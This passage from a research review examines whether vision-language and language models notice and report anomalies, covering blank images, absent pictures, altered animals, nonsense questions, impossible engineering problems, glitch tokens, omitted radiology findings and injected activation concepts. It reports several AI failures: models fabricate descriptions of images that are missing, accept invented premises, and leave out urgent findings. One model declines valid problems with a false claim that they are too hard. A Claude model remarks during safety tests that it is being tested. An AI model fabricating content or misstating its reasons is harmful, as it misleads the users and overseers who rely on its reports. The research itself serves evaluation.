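The old rule may also explain why an attempt to fix the problem made it worse. Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its answers to real pictures over its responses to black ones, using examples that the old rule had labelled visual sycophancy. The model then made up answers to 99.7% of questions about black pictures, up from 45.8% before training. They attribute this to the model memorising the preferred answers. But in the evaluation data, about 65% of this model's cases that the old rule labelled visual sycophancy were refusals. If the training examples were similar, the training mostly penalised the model for correctly refusing to answer.

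The failed training also moved the two quantities the study was designed to compare in opposite directions. LAD rose from 3.85 to 9.04, while refusals almost disappeared. By this measure, the model became more sensitive to the blank but reported it less. However, LAD is a difference between two conditions, so it can also rise because the statements became less probable with real pictures.

### What the probe and the score detect

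In eight of the nine models, the linear probes separated black pictures from real ones with an accuracy of at least 0.996 from the first layer of the language model onwards. In the ninth, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the probe did worse than chance at first but reached 1.00 by the fourth layer. That model brings picture information into the text through separate connections at certain layers. The probe seems to succeed as soon as any information from the picture reaches the activations it reads.

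A probe that responded to brightness would also produce this result. Hong and Quan offer two controls. When they gave real-picture activations random labels, the probe fell to chance. This shows that it can't separate just any two sets of activations, but not what separates the black pictures from the real ones. When they replaced the black pictures with noise, the probe still reached 0.99. They argue that noise has natural low-level statistics, so the probe can't be relying on simple pixel properties. But neighbouring pixels are usually similar in a photograph and unrelated in this noise, so a very short program could tell the two apart.

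A more demanding control would use pictures that look ordinary but lack what the question asks about. The study's unrelated pictures are suitable, but its probes covered only black pictures and noise. Photographs taken at night would also help, because a probe that flags them as blank has learned to detect darkness.

LAD is better evidence because it involves relevant statements, but it is narrower than its name suggests. It mostly measures whether the model would describe the picture as black, rather than whether it would describe the question as unanswerable. When Hong and Quan used only the statement "I cannot determine the answer from this image", 96.3% of cases fell below the threshold for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as did 81.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B, even though that model almost always refuses. Statements such as "The image is completely black" alone reproduced nearly all the original labels.

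Models with higher average LAD scores tend to make up answers to black pictures less often, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. This partly follows from how LAD is defined, because it measures the probability of the kind of sentence that counts as a report. But LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Pixtral-12B have nearly the same average LAD (3.02 and 3.12), and they made up answers to 14.2% and 91.0% of the questions, respectively.

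None of this shows that the signal influences the response. Hong and Quan cite a 2026 study by Zhang, *Encoded but disconnected*, which used patching. This method copies activations from one run of a model into another. In many cases where VLMs answered wrongly, a probe could read the right answer from the middle layers, but patching those activations had no causal effect.

### Questions about a picture nobody attached

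Unlike a black image, a missing image gives the model no vectors from the image component. The only anomaly is that the text refers to an image that isn't there, much as the question about Einstein's second Nobel Prize refers to a prize he never won.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", across 20 categories. They sent the questions without the pictures to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions without mentioning that the picture was missing or expressing any doubt. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and said there were "ninety-eight" people in a crowd, though it had been shown neither. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5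 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues call these answers mirages and distinguish them from ordinary hallucinations, in which a model gets details of a real input wrong. In a mirage, the model invents the whole input.

The rate of mirages depends heavily on the instructions. When Asadi and colleagues added a standard line telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, most models gave mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat applications mentioned the missing image more often than their API versions did, but adding a line that falsely said the message had one attachment removed the difference. A model that goes along with that line may be trusting the user rather than failing to register that nothing is attached. The researchers used the same false line when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical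 images. Its answers included heart attacks, melanoma and other urgent conditions far more often than one would expect if it filled gaps with the most ordinary findings.

Models also do surprisingly well on picture tests without the pictures. Across six tests, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, though these figures don't correct for lucky guesses. On a microscopy test of 1,042 multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with the pictures and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. If every question has five options, random guessing would get 20% right, and the model kept a smaller but still large share of its advantage over guessing, about 57%.

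GPT-5.1 became less accurate when the instructions said the picture was missing and asked for a best guess. On a test covering 30 academic subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 and worse in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if it has a picture, but not when it guesses. They may be right, but the warning also changed the task by asking for reasons, and they did not look inside the model. The result shows that a model can answer correctly while behaving as if it has a picture that is missing, so checking its answers won't reveal the problem.

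Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for something similar in activations when a picture is present. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in much the same words without the picture, and non-mirage if the model objected when the picture was missing. They trained linear probes on matched pairs for two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. The probes were right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the test, while a simple classifier that used only the words of the response was right 45% to 67% of the time. The probes did better on every test, but in one case by less than two percentage points. A better text classifier might close more of the gap.

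Another of their probes, which used the difference between the activations with and without the picture, did far better, with accuracies up to 97.4%. However, its labels came from comparing the model's responses with and without the picture, and in many of the tests the activations were averaged over the words of those same responses. Nearly identical responses should produce only a small difference in activations, so the probe may partly have learned the rule used to assign its labels.

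Ben-Levi and colleagues think that a model produces mirages either by answering from the wording of the question alone or by forming something like an internal image of what the picture would show. Their evidence is that the probes were most accurate on a set of radiology questions whose wording offers few clues to the answer. They call the idea a hypothesis and the evidence correlational, which seems right, since a difference in accuracy between test sets could have many other causes.

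### Teaching a model to decline

Standard training gives a model little reason to report a missing picture. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, a paper from October, make this precise. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the picture. The lowest average loss a model can reach by using the picture is the entropy H(A | Q, V), and the lowest it can reach by ignoring the picture is H(A | Q). The difference is

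H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

which is the information the picture adds once the question is known. If the wording alone makes one of two answers 90% likely and the picture settles the matter, ignoring the picture costs about 0.47 bits per answer. If the wording makes it 99% likely, the cost is only 0.08 bits. The training data also contains no absent or mismatched pictures, on their account, so nothing in the loss determines how the model should respond to them.

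The remedy is to include missing and mismatched pictures in training. Ahmed and colleagues paired each training question with the right picture, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind (for example, another chest X-ray) and one from a different field. They trained the model to answer when the picture was right and decline otherwise. Before that, they trained the component that connects pictures to the language model to match questions with the right pictures. They tried this on ten models, repeating some with different random seeds.

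Before training, the models answered 45% to 88% of the questions with black or wrong pictures as if the picture supported the question. Afterwards the rate was between 3% and 18%. These figures are probably too high, because the judging model agreed only moderately with human labels and flagged too many responses. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs:

| Picture | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
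| Black: answers as if valid | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| From another field: answers as if valid | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same kind: answers as if valid | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right picture: declines | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row matters because a model can stop missing anomalies just by declining more often. A rough check is d′, a signal detection measure of how well the model separates anomalous pictures from valid ones, if every response that isn't a mirage counts as a hit and every refusal of a valid picture counts as a false alarm. For black pictures, d′ rises from about 1.3 to 3.7, so the training did improve the separation. For wrong pictures of the same kind, it falls from about 2.3 to 1.7, so the model could be missing fewer of them only because it declines more often. The check is inexact because the judge also credits responses that correctly describe the wrong picture, even if they don't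 report a problem. Two training runs of InternVL3-8B show the same trade-off. One cut mirages to 2.9%, but the model then declined 44.3% of the valid pictures. The other cut mirages to 13.5%, and the model declined 6.2%.

Ahmed and colleagues also varied the training examples. When they trained the model on only valid and black pictures, it stopped answering questions about black pictures but still answered 91.6% of questions about each type of wrong picture. Training it on examples of declining unanswerable text questions, with the right picture attached, left the overall answer rate at 77.3%. So a model that reliably reports blank pictures may not have learned to check whether a picture fits the question.

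Some of the information was available before training. When the researchers used a probe of the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hidden states to reject inputs before the model answered, the mirage rate fell to 5.4%, compared with 6.0% for the trained model on the same questions. However, the probe rejected 38.2% of valid pictures, while the trained model rejected 29.2%. SigLIP, a separate program that matches pictures with text, also did about as well as the trained model. As with other detectors, the model may not use the same signal when it declines to answer.

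Instructions also greatly change the untrained model's behaviour. Telling it to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%, while telling it to abstain when necessary lowered the rate to 7.0% but made it decline to answer for 38.0% of valid pictures. The pictures were the same throughout, so a low reporting rate under one set of instructions can't measure what the model detected.

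### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

Odd pictures are a harder test because nothing is missing. *Vision Language Models are Biased*, the source of the leg-counting result, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from 2025. The researchers used an image generator to add a leg to each of 23 birds and 68 mammals, and checked every picture by hand. All five models answered correctly about the unaltered subjects. On the altered animals, their accuracy averaged 2.12%, ranging from zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 9.52% for GPT-4.1.

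*Vision Language Models are Biased* tested models on seven kinds of altered images, including animals' legs, logos, flags, chessboards and optical illusions. Average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of answers would have been right for the normal version. The models resemble Bruner and Postman's students, who confidently named ordinary cards when shown trick ones. On yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", accuracy on altered images was 25.11%, well below the 50% expected from random answers.

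Perfect scores on normal pictures don't prove that the models can count legs, since a model that recognises a dog can answer "four" without counting. Poor counting probably explains part of the failure. Two models trained specifically to count, Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36.02% on the whole set. But removing the background more than doubled the five models' accuracy, to 38.14%, which suggests that recognising a familiar scene makes them more likely to give the familiar answer. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

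The paper also reports that a linear probe on vision components reached 95.26% on the leg task, and concludes that the information is present but the language model's expectations override it. The five tested models are closed, so the probe presumably ran on components from other models. The altered pictures had also been edited an extra time, which may have left traces that the probe could use. The result is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the models that failed had represented the extra leg internally.

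These questions also require the model to answer with a number in curly brackets, so it has no way to report the anomaly. The test measures only whether the anomaly affects the answer.

The same researchers found that GPT-5 and Grok 4 did similarly poorly on their pictures. Newer models have scored higher on similar tests, but still not well. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents PriVE-Bench, a set of paired normal and altered pictures. The altered ones show camels with the wrong number of humps, birds with extra wings and brain scans in which the tumour comes from a different type of scan. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the normal pictures to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 70.7% to 46.6%. The higher scores don't necessarily mean that the models improved, because PriVE-Bench covers different subjects and some of its questions are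 multiple choice or yes-or-no.

To make the test harder, Sun and colleagues also reminded the model of what is normal before asking about the picture. They labelled each response as correct, as the expected but wrong answer, or as something else, to separate errors based on what is normal from other errors. They then drew boxes around the altered part or enlarged it, without stating what was wrong. Enlargements and crops helped the two closed models, but had little effect on several open ones or made them worse. If a model still gives the usual answer after the altered part, such as an extra wing, has been enlarged, a failure to look in the right place can't fully explain the error.

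The newest models in these studies date from late 2025. Qwen3-VL's results with blank pictures show how much can change in one generation, so these rates may not apply to later models.

### Odd ones out, and oddities of real life

Vision-language models often miscount when something is anomalous only because it differs from the rest of the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* includes grids in which the number of marks per cell follows a regular pattern except in one cell. The five models counted the marks in the odd cell correctly 22.44% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers were the number that the pattern predicts. The researchers made up these patterns, so the models can't have learned them from the web, and a few neighbouring cells are evidently enough to create a misleading expectation.

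*Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) introduced SalBench, a benchmark that uses displays such as one large circle among small ones. The model has to identify what makes the odd item different, for example its colour, size or orientation. People see these differences at a glance, but GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored only 47.6%. Because the model is told that something is odd, a reluctance to mention anomalies can't explain the errors, but they could still come from difficulty in naming the difference rather than detecting it.

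CAVE, the collection of real-life anomalies from Reddit, has the most natural pictures and comes closest to testing whether models report anomalies. Bhagwatkar and colleagues asked VLMs to describe what was wrong in each picture, explain why it was odd and justify how it could have happened. Leading models struggled even with elaborate prompts. As in SalBench, the prompt implies that the picture may contain an anomaly, so success would show that a model can identify one when asked, but not that it would mention one while answering another question.

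### Impossible events

Infants can't report anything, so psychologists measure how long they look. Infants tend to look longer at an impossible event, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen, than at a similar possible one. Researchers call this the violation-of-expectation method, and a similar method can be used on models that predict video.

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested models on pairs of matched clips, one possible and one impossible. Their main model, V-JEPA, learns by predicting the activations that hidden parts of a video would produce, rather than the pixels. The researchers showed it the start of a clip, let it predict what came next, and measured the distance between the predicted and actual activations. They used this prediction error as a measure of surprise.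 The model was right about a pair if the impossible clip gave the larger error, so chance is 50%.

V-JEPA was right about 98% of the time on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, but was less accurate on two other sets. Models that predict pixels were much closer to chance. This resembles the problem with image likelihoods, where low-level details outweighed the differences that mattered.

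Garrido and colleagues also asked multimodal language models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, which clip was impossible. These models performed close to chance. This doesn't show that they detected the impossible event and failed to report it, because the detection signal came from a different model, V-JEPA. V-JEPA can't answer questions, and the researchers themselves compared its two errors and picked the larger. Testing whether a language model registers an impossible event that it fails to report would require measuring a comparable signal inside that model while it processes the same clips.

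## Do language models object to nonsense and mention what they were not asked about?

A text-only question can be nonsensical because it asks for a quantity that doesn't exist or describes a situation that can't occur. Language models answer many such questions at length. It is easy to measure how often they object, because an objection appears in the reply, but harder to find out why a model didn't object. It may have taken the question at face value, or it may have recognised the problem and tried to help anyway.

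### A hundred nonsensical questions

*BullshitBench v2* (Peter Gostev, 2026) contains 100 questions that have no sensible answer, with 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions combine real professional terms in a way that looks legitimate. For example, one legal question is about the "Fiduciary Intensity" of parts of a board resolution. Directors do have fiduciary duties, but "fiduciary intensity" is an invented measure.

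Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every reply. A reply gets 2 points if it rejects the premise (clear pushback), 1 if it mentions a problem but still goes along with the question (partial challenge), and 0 if it treats the question as valid (accepted nonsense). The final score is the average of the three grades.

Arena, a site that compares AI models, published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The share of replies with clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%. The table shows one model from each of seven developers.

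| Developer | Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | 67% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | 2% |

Claude models took the top 11 places. Anthropic's scores rose quickly, from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Sonnet 4.6, whereas Google's fell from 48% for Gemini 3 Pro to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In May 2026, Gostev added the chat version of GPT-5.5, which pushed back clearly on 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27.

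Model size doesn't explain much of the spread. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion. Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense, and that Anthropic's training probably did so. That seems likely, though nobody outside the companies can compare their training methods directly.

### Objecting and then answering anyway

*BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, a self-published analysis of 8,000 of the benchmark's replies, argues that the scores depend on the style of a reply as well as on whether the model detected the nonsense. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "fiduciary intensity" is "not a standard legal term", but then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the reply zero, the same grade as a reply that showed no sign of recognising the problem. Yet Gostev labels the share of clear pushback a "detection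 rate" in the benchmark's charts.

To estimate how common such replies are, the critic searched for phrases like "nonsensical" and "not a real concept". They appeared in 194 of the 3,242 replies with the lowest grade, about 6%. The true share may be higher, because the same phrases appeared in only about a third of the top-graded replies, all of which presumably objected in some way. If the search also missed two-thirds of the objections in the failing replies, the share would be about 18%. A broader search matched 25%, but it counted words like "metaphor", which are poor evidence that the model detected anything because they were more common in failing replies than in passing ones.

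The criticism affects how to interpret the scores more than it affects the ranking. When the critic gave one point to each failing reply that contained an explicit objection, OpenAI's average rose from 0.769 to 0.782 and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364. A phrase search can't show whether a model recognised the nonsense but didn't mention it, so most of the failing replies remain ambiguous.

The grades are also somewhat noisy. The judges disagreed on about 30% of the replies, and Gemini hardly ever used the middle grade. The GPT judge graded OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher on average than the other two judges did. The Claude judge graded Claude models slightly lower than the other judges did, so bias in that judge doesn't explain Anthropic's lead.

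Reasoning for longer before answering doesn't reliably help. Arena found that it lowered the scores of several model families, and suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to construct an answer. The critic compared 25 models with and without extra reasoning and found that 8 improved, 11 got worse and 6 hardly changed.

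The critic blames the grading instructions, which have the grader judge whether the answer outweighs the objection. For models other than Claude, extra reasoning lengthened replies by an average of 155 characters, and a longer answer can make an objection less prominent. But the correlation between the change in length and the change in score was only −0.38, which accounts for about 14% of the variation. Accepting the nonsense could also be what lengthens the reply, because a model that accepts a nonsensical premise has more to write about. Without extra reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered one legal question with "There is zero attributable elasticity." With it, the model called the question magnificent and offered to synthesise an answer from cognitive and legal theory. The critic takes this as a sign of deeper understanding, but the extra reasoning may just have led the model to accept the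 nonsense.

A more serious gap is that Gostev describes all 100 questions as nonsense and mentions no sound ones for comparison. A model that rejected every question would get a perfect score, so the benchmark measures how often models reject nonsense but not how often they wrongly reject sound questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably doesn't reject most ordinary finance questions, or its users would have complained, but it could still reject unusual but sensible ones more often than competing models do.

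### Impossible problems and their valid twins

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, included the missing comparison between impossible and valid problems. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems that differ in one number or assumption, which makes one problem in each pair physically impossible. Two independent methods of calculation had to agree on every answer. The instructions didn't warn the models about flaws, and the models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve". Rejecting the impossible problem counted as a hit, and rejecting the valid one counted as a false alarm.

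In one pair of problems, loads press on a beam that rests on a bed, which can push the beam up but can't pull it down. A correct calculation shows the left end lifting by 3.49 millimetres, but the flawed problem adds that a gauge there measured a downward movement of 2.84 millimetres. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and chose "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 pointed it out too, but then ignored the gauge, calculated the rest and chose "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that the reading confirmed that the beam was touching the bed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the reading. Both also chose "solved", so that status doesn't show whether a model reported the contradiction.

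Rejection rates varied as widely as on BullshitBench. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at mechanics doesn't fully explain the differences. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems, compared with 7 for Opus 4.8, but solved fewer of a separate set of 25 valid problems (16, compared with 19).

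Most models rarely rejected a valid problem, but gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, rejected 14 valid problems and 10 impossible ones, each time saying the calculation was too hard to do by hand. If the test had included only impossible problems, gpt-oss-120b would have seemed better at detecting flaws than Opus 4.8. The other 13 models named the right flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections, so they weren't just refusing difficult work.

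Yang and Wang also examined replies in which models failed to reject an impossible problem. This happened in 12 of 90 replies from Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. All 12 stated the flaw, and in 11 the model solved a corrected version of the problem. Five of those 11 mentioned the correction only in the prose, not in the field for giving a reason, so a program that read only the structured part of the reply would have missed it.

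Older models failed in other ways. In 14 replies, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from the result. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight replies that were not counted as rejections, and in five of these it still gave numbers for a state it had just called impossible.

Language models sorted the replies into these categories, and nobody checked the sorting by hand. Yang and Wang also settled on the categories after seeing where the raters disagreed. The finding about corrected problems is better supported, because they compared the numbers in those replies with the answers to the corrected versions.

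The available options also affected how often models objected. "Cannot solve" is an awkward label for a problem that the model has just repaired and solved. Yang and Wang retested four models from one company with the status "flawed" instead, and asked them to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. Being asked about defects may have made the models look harder for them, as well as changing how they labelled what they found.

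### Sentences that make sense in the right story

No calculation can prove that an ordinary sentence is nonsense. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) took 200 sentences from five collections that linguists and computer scientists use as examples of impossible or meaningless language. Crowd workers rated each sentence from 1 ("nonsensical") to 7 ("makes sense"), then rated it again after reading a short context that a language model had written to make sense of it.

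Without a context, the average rating was about 3.9, near the middle of the scale. Some of the supposedly impossible sentences were quite ordinary, such as "You use a false needle to draw a thread." Contexts from Phi 4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, raised the average to 5.33, and those from Llama 3.1 8B raised it to 5.38. The rating for "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" rose from 1 to 6 when Llama described lightning that made the figures in a painting appear to run. Neither model found a context that made sense of "The posterity conducts the origin."

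Individual ratings were unreliable, with a rank correlation of only 0.164 between two people's ratings of the same sentence. Noisy ratings at the bottom of a scale tend to rise the second time even without added context, but this can't explain an increase of about 1.5 points in the overall average. People may still have rated a sentence more generously after reading a paragraph that argued for it, and the study didn't compare these contexts with irrelevant ones.

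Phi and Llama also rated the sentences, and without a context they gave much lower ratings than people did. Llama's most common rating was 1 and Phi's was 2. Olsen and Padó suggest that people may have imagined a context, partly because they alternated between sentences with and without one, while the models rated each sentence in isolation. If so, the models called sentences nonsensical even though they could write contexts that made those sentences meaningful to people. A context raised the models' ratings too, and Llama's ratings changed in almost the same way as people's.

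This makes it harder to decide when a model should object. Asked for a context for "Small bush wins no more", a model described it as a poker saying, but Olsen and Padó found no instances of it online. The request was to make the sentence meaningful, so inventing a context was reasonable, but presenting it as fact was not. A model that defines "fiduciary intensity" for someone who wants legal advice also presents an invented meaning as fact, but without having been asked to invent one. Whether a model should object to a phrase or interpret it therefore depends on the conversation, and a detector given only the phrase can't determine which is appropriate.

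### Words a model hardly learned

Some inputs that look ordinary to people are unfamiliar to a model. Developers build a model's vocabulary of tokens from character sequences that are common in a sample of text, usually before they train the model. If a sequence is common in that sample but nearly absent from the training data, the model hardly learns to use the resulting token, which researchers call a glitch token.

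The best-known glitch token is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that got its own token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins asked OpenAI's models to repeat the name and got "distribute" instead. With other glitch tokens, the models made up different words or claimed they couldn't hear the user. They didn't usually mention that the input contained a string they couldn't read.

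In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo showed how to find these tokens from a model's weights. Every token has an input vector, which training adjusts when the token occurs in the text. Many developers also shrink all the weights slightly at each training step, so the vector of a token that never occurs can end up unusually short. Each token also has an output vector, which the model uses to score possible next words. Training pushes the output vectors of unused tokens in similar directions, because none of them is ever the right answer. Land and Bartolo ranked tokens by signs like these, then confirmed the likely candidates by asking the model to repeat them.

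*GlitchProber* (2024) later trained a classifier to pick out glitch tokens from attention patterns and activations in a model's middle layers, though the model itself may not use the information the classifier found. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) gives examples from a newer model, which read the fragment "CHANTABILITY" as "MERCHANTABILITY", a word common in software licences.

Glitch tokens are among the clearest cases of unfamiliar input because they almost never appear in the training data. A familiarity signal like the one for unknown names might respond to them, but the model has had little chance to learn what their vectors mean or how to describe them. The tests mostly score whether a model can repeat the token, so they don't reliably measure how often models remark that something is wrong with it.

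### Findings outside the question

A model can also leave out something important because the question was about something else. Shin tested this with 64 short radiology texts, each describing a lung nodule along with a more urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure or free air below the diaphragm. Shin gave each text to four models with three separate instructions: to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, and to report all clinically significant findings.

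| Model | Work-up of the nodule | Only the nodule | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.09 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |

The table shows how often each model reported the urgent finding. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best score on BullshitBench, left it out of about half its work-ups. So a model can be good at objecting to nonsense questions and still fail to mention something it was not asked about.

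Shin also made 48 test images by pasting a yellow star or a faint disc onto the lungs in 12 chest images, in two positions each. When asked to count pairs of ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the object. The two Claude models mentioned the star about half the time. When asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected, the four models reported the star in 79% to 96% of cases.

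The same models also looked at images without an added object. They never reported one while counting ribs, but under the open instruction GPT-4o did in 36% of cases and the Claude models in at most 18%. After allowing for these false alarms, Shin found a sensitivity (d′) between 1.38 and 2.32, so the models could distinguish images with an object from those without one. The image set included two pictures that were duplicates and two others that weren't X-rays, but leaving these out didn't change the direction of the results.

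When the prompt forbids mentioning anything else, a model that leaves out other findings is doing what the user asked. That defense is weaker when the prompt requests a work-up, because the request doesn't forbid anything, and a doctor who wrote up the nodule but left out the collapsed lung would be faulted for the omission.

Shin replies that the people who missed the gorilla were also following an instruction, to count passes. On this view, an instruction is how the experimenter directs attention, in people or in models. But the experimenters then asked those people whether they had seen anything unusual, and many said no. Shin didn't ask the models a similar question after the narrow task. The model received the open instruction in a separate run. That run shows that the model can report the finding when asked, but it doesn't show that the model had failed to register the finding during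 the narrow task.

The models are especially unlikely to have missed the finding in the radiology texts, because the text states it in words. Shin also attributes the omission to how the instruction limits the report rather than to perception, and a further test supports this. When the prompt contained one question about the nodule, replies averaged 189 characters and almost never included the urgent finding. With three questions, replies were longer and Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding 88% of the time. The OpenAI models still never did, so a lack of space can't be the whole explanation.

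Larger models also differed. GPT-5 left out the urgent finding in every valid reply to the narrow instructions, but many of its responses were empty, so only nine of its work-ups could be compared with an open reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the finding at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in at least 83% of cases, and in 96% even when the instruction said that mentioning other findings would count as a failure. In one reply it called the finding something it "can't ethically ignore". The same model rejected only 7 of Yang and Wang's 30 impossible problems, so being likely to mention an urgent medical finding evidently doesn't make it equally likely to reject a flawed calculation, though the flaw is also harder to find.

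The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Shin worked alone, built the 64 texts by combining eight descriptions of nodules with eight urgent findings, and used two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and Haiku 4.5, as judges. Using only GPT-4o mini to judge Haiku's replies didn't change the main results. The judges also read only the first 1,500 characters of each reply, so they could have missed a warning near the end. When Shin repeated the work-up test three weeks later and had the judges read whole replies, the two OpenAI models reported the finding 19% to 20% of the time, about twice as often as before. The gap is still very large, but the original figures probably overstated it somewhat.

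A second model can recover much of what the first leaves out. Shin gave GPT-4o mini's work-ups, along with the original texts, to Sonnet 4.6 and asked it to flag any critical omission. Sonnet caught the missing finding in all 24 cases and raised three false alerts on 24 texts with nothing to flag. A hospital could use such a check, but the warning would come from a model told to look for omissions, and the first model's report would be no more complete.

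Models sometimes comment on their input without being asked. Some remark that a prompt looks artificial, especially during safety tests, where an implausible story can reveal the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model voiced such a suspicion in about 13% of its conversations with an automated tester. All of those conversations were tests, so the figure doesn't show how often the model tells real users that they seem to be testing it.

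## Can a model report a disturbance injected into its activations?

When a model mentions a blank picture or a collapsed lung, it may only be describing its input. Researchers can rule this out by changing the model's activations while it runs and leaving the text alone. The prompt is then the same with and without the disturbance, so the model can't use it to tell the two cases apart. If the model reports a disturbance more often when there is one, its reports depend on internal information that an observer of the text lacks, as privileged access requires.

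A model can correctly report a disturbance without recognising it. Any change to the activations can alter the answer, and one that happens to make the word "yes" more probable would produce correct reports. Much of the disagreement about these experiments is over how much of the effect arises this way.

### Adding a concept to the activations

The usual test is concept injection, which comes from Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey works at Anthropic and tested nine of its Claude models. To get a vector for a concept such as bread, he prompted the model with "Tell me about bread" and recorded one layer's activations just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. This removes what the requests have in common and leaves a vector v that roughly represents bread.

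While the model processed a different prompt, he added a multiple of v to the activation vector h at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the strength of the injection. For example, if h is (3, −1, 2), v is (1, 0, −2) and α is 2, the next layer receives (5, −1, −2), though real activation vectors have thousands of entries. Ferrando and colleagues used the same operation to make Gemma decline questions, but Lindsey also asked the model whether it had noticed the injection.

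In his prompt, he tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on half the trials. He then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues while the model answers. A trial counts as a success only if the answer is coherent, affirms the detection before mentioning the concept, and identifies the concept correctly.

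The order matters because an injection also makes the model more likely to write about the concept, and the model can then infer the injection from its own text. In one trial, the model first denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state and changed its answer to yes, a conclusion that a reader could also have drawn from the text alone.

A weak injection often has no visible effect, and a very strong one produces garbled text. At intermediate strengths, the model can deny that a concept is present even while the concept influences its answer. With "ocean" injected, the model wrote: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

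### Success in one trial out of five

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. None of the publicly released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. This is good evidence of caution, though it is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The 20% figure may slightly overstate performance because it comes from the best of several settings, with 50 concepts each, but it also excludes trials where the model detected something and misnamed it.

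The low success rate may also understate how much information the model had. Like the cautious observer in the signal detection example, the model may need strong evidence before it answers yes.

Lindsey checked whether the vectors simply made the model say yes to anything by injecting them while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. It didn't say yes any more often. He also checked whether the model might claim a detection as a pretext for talking about the injected concept, such as bread. When the prompt invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

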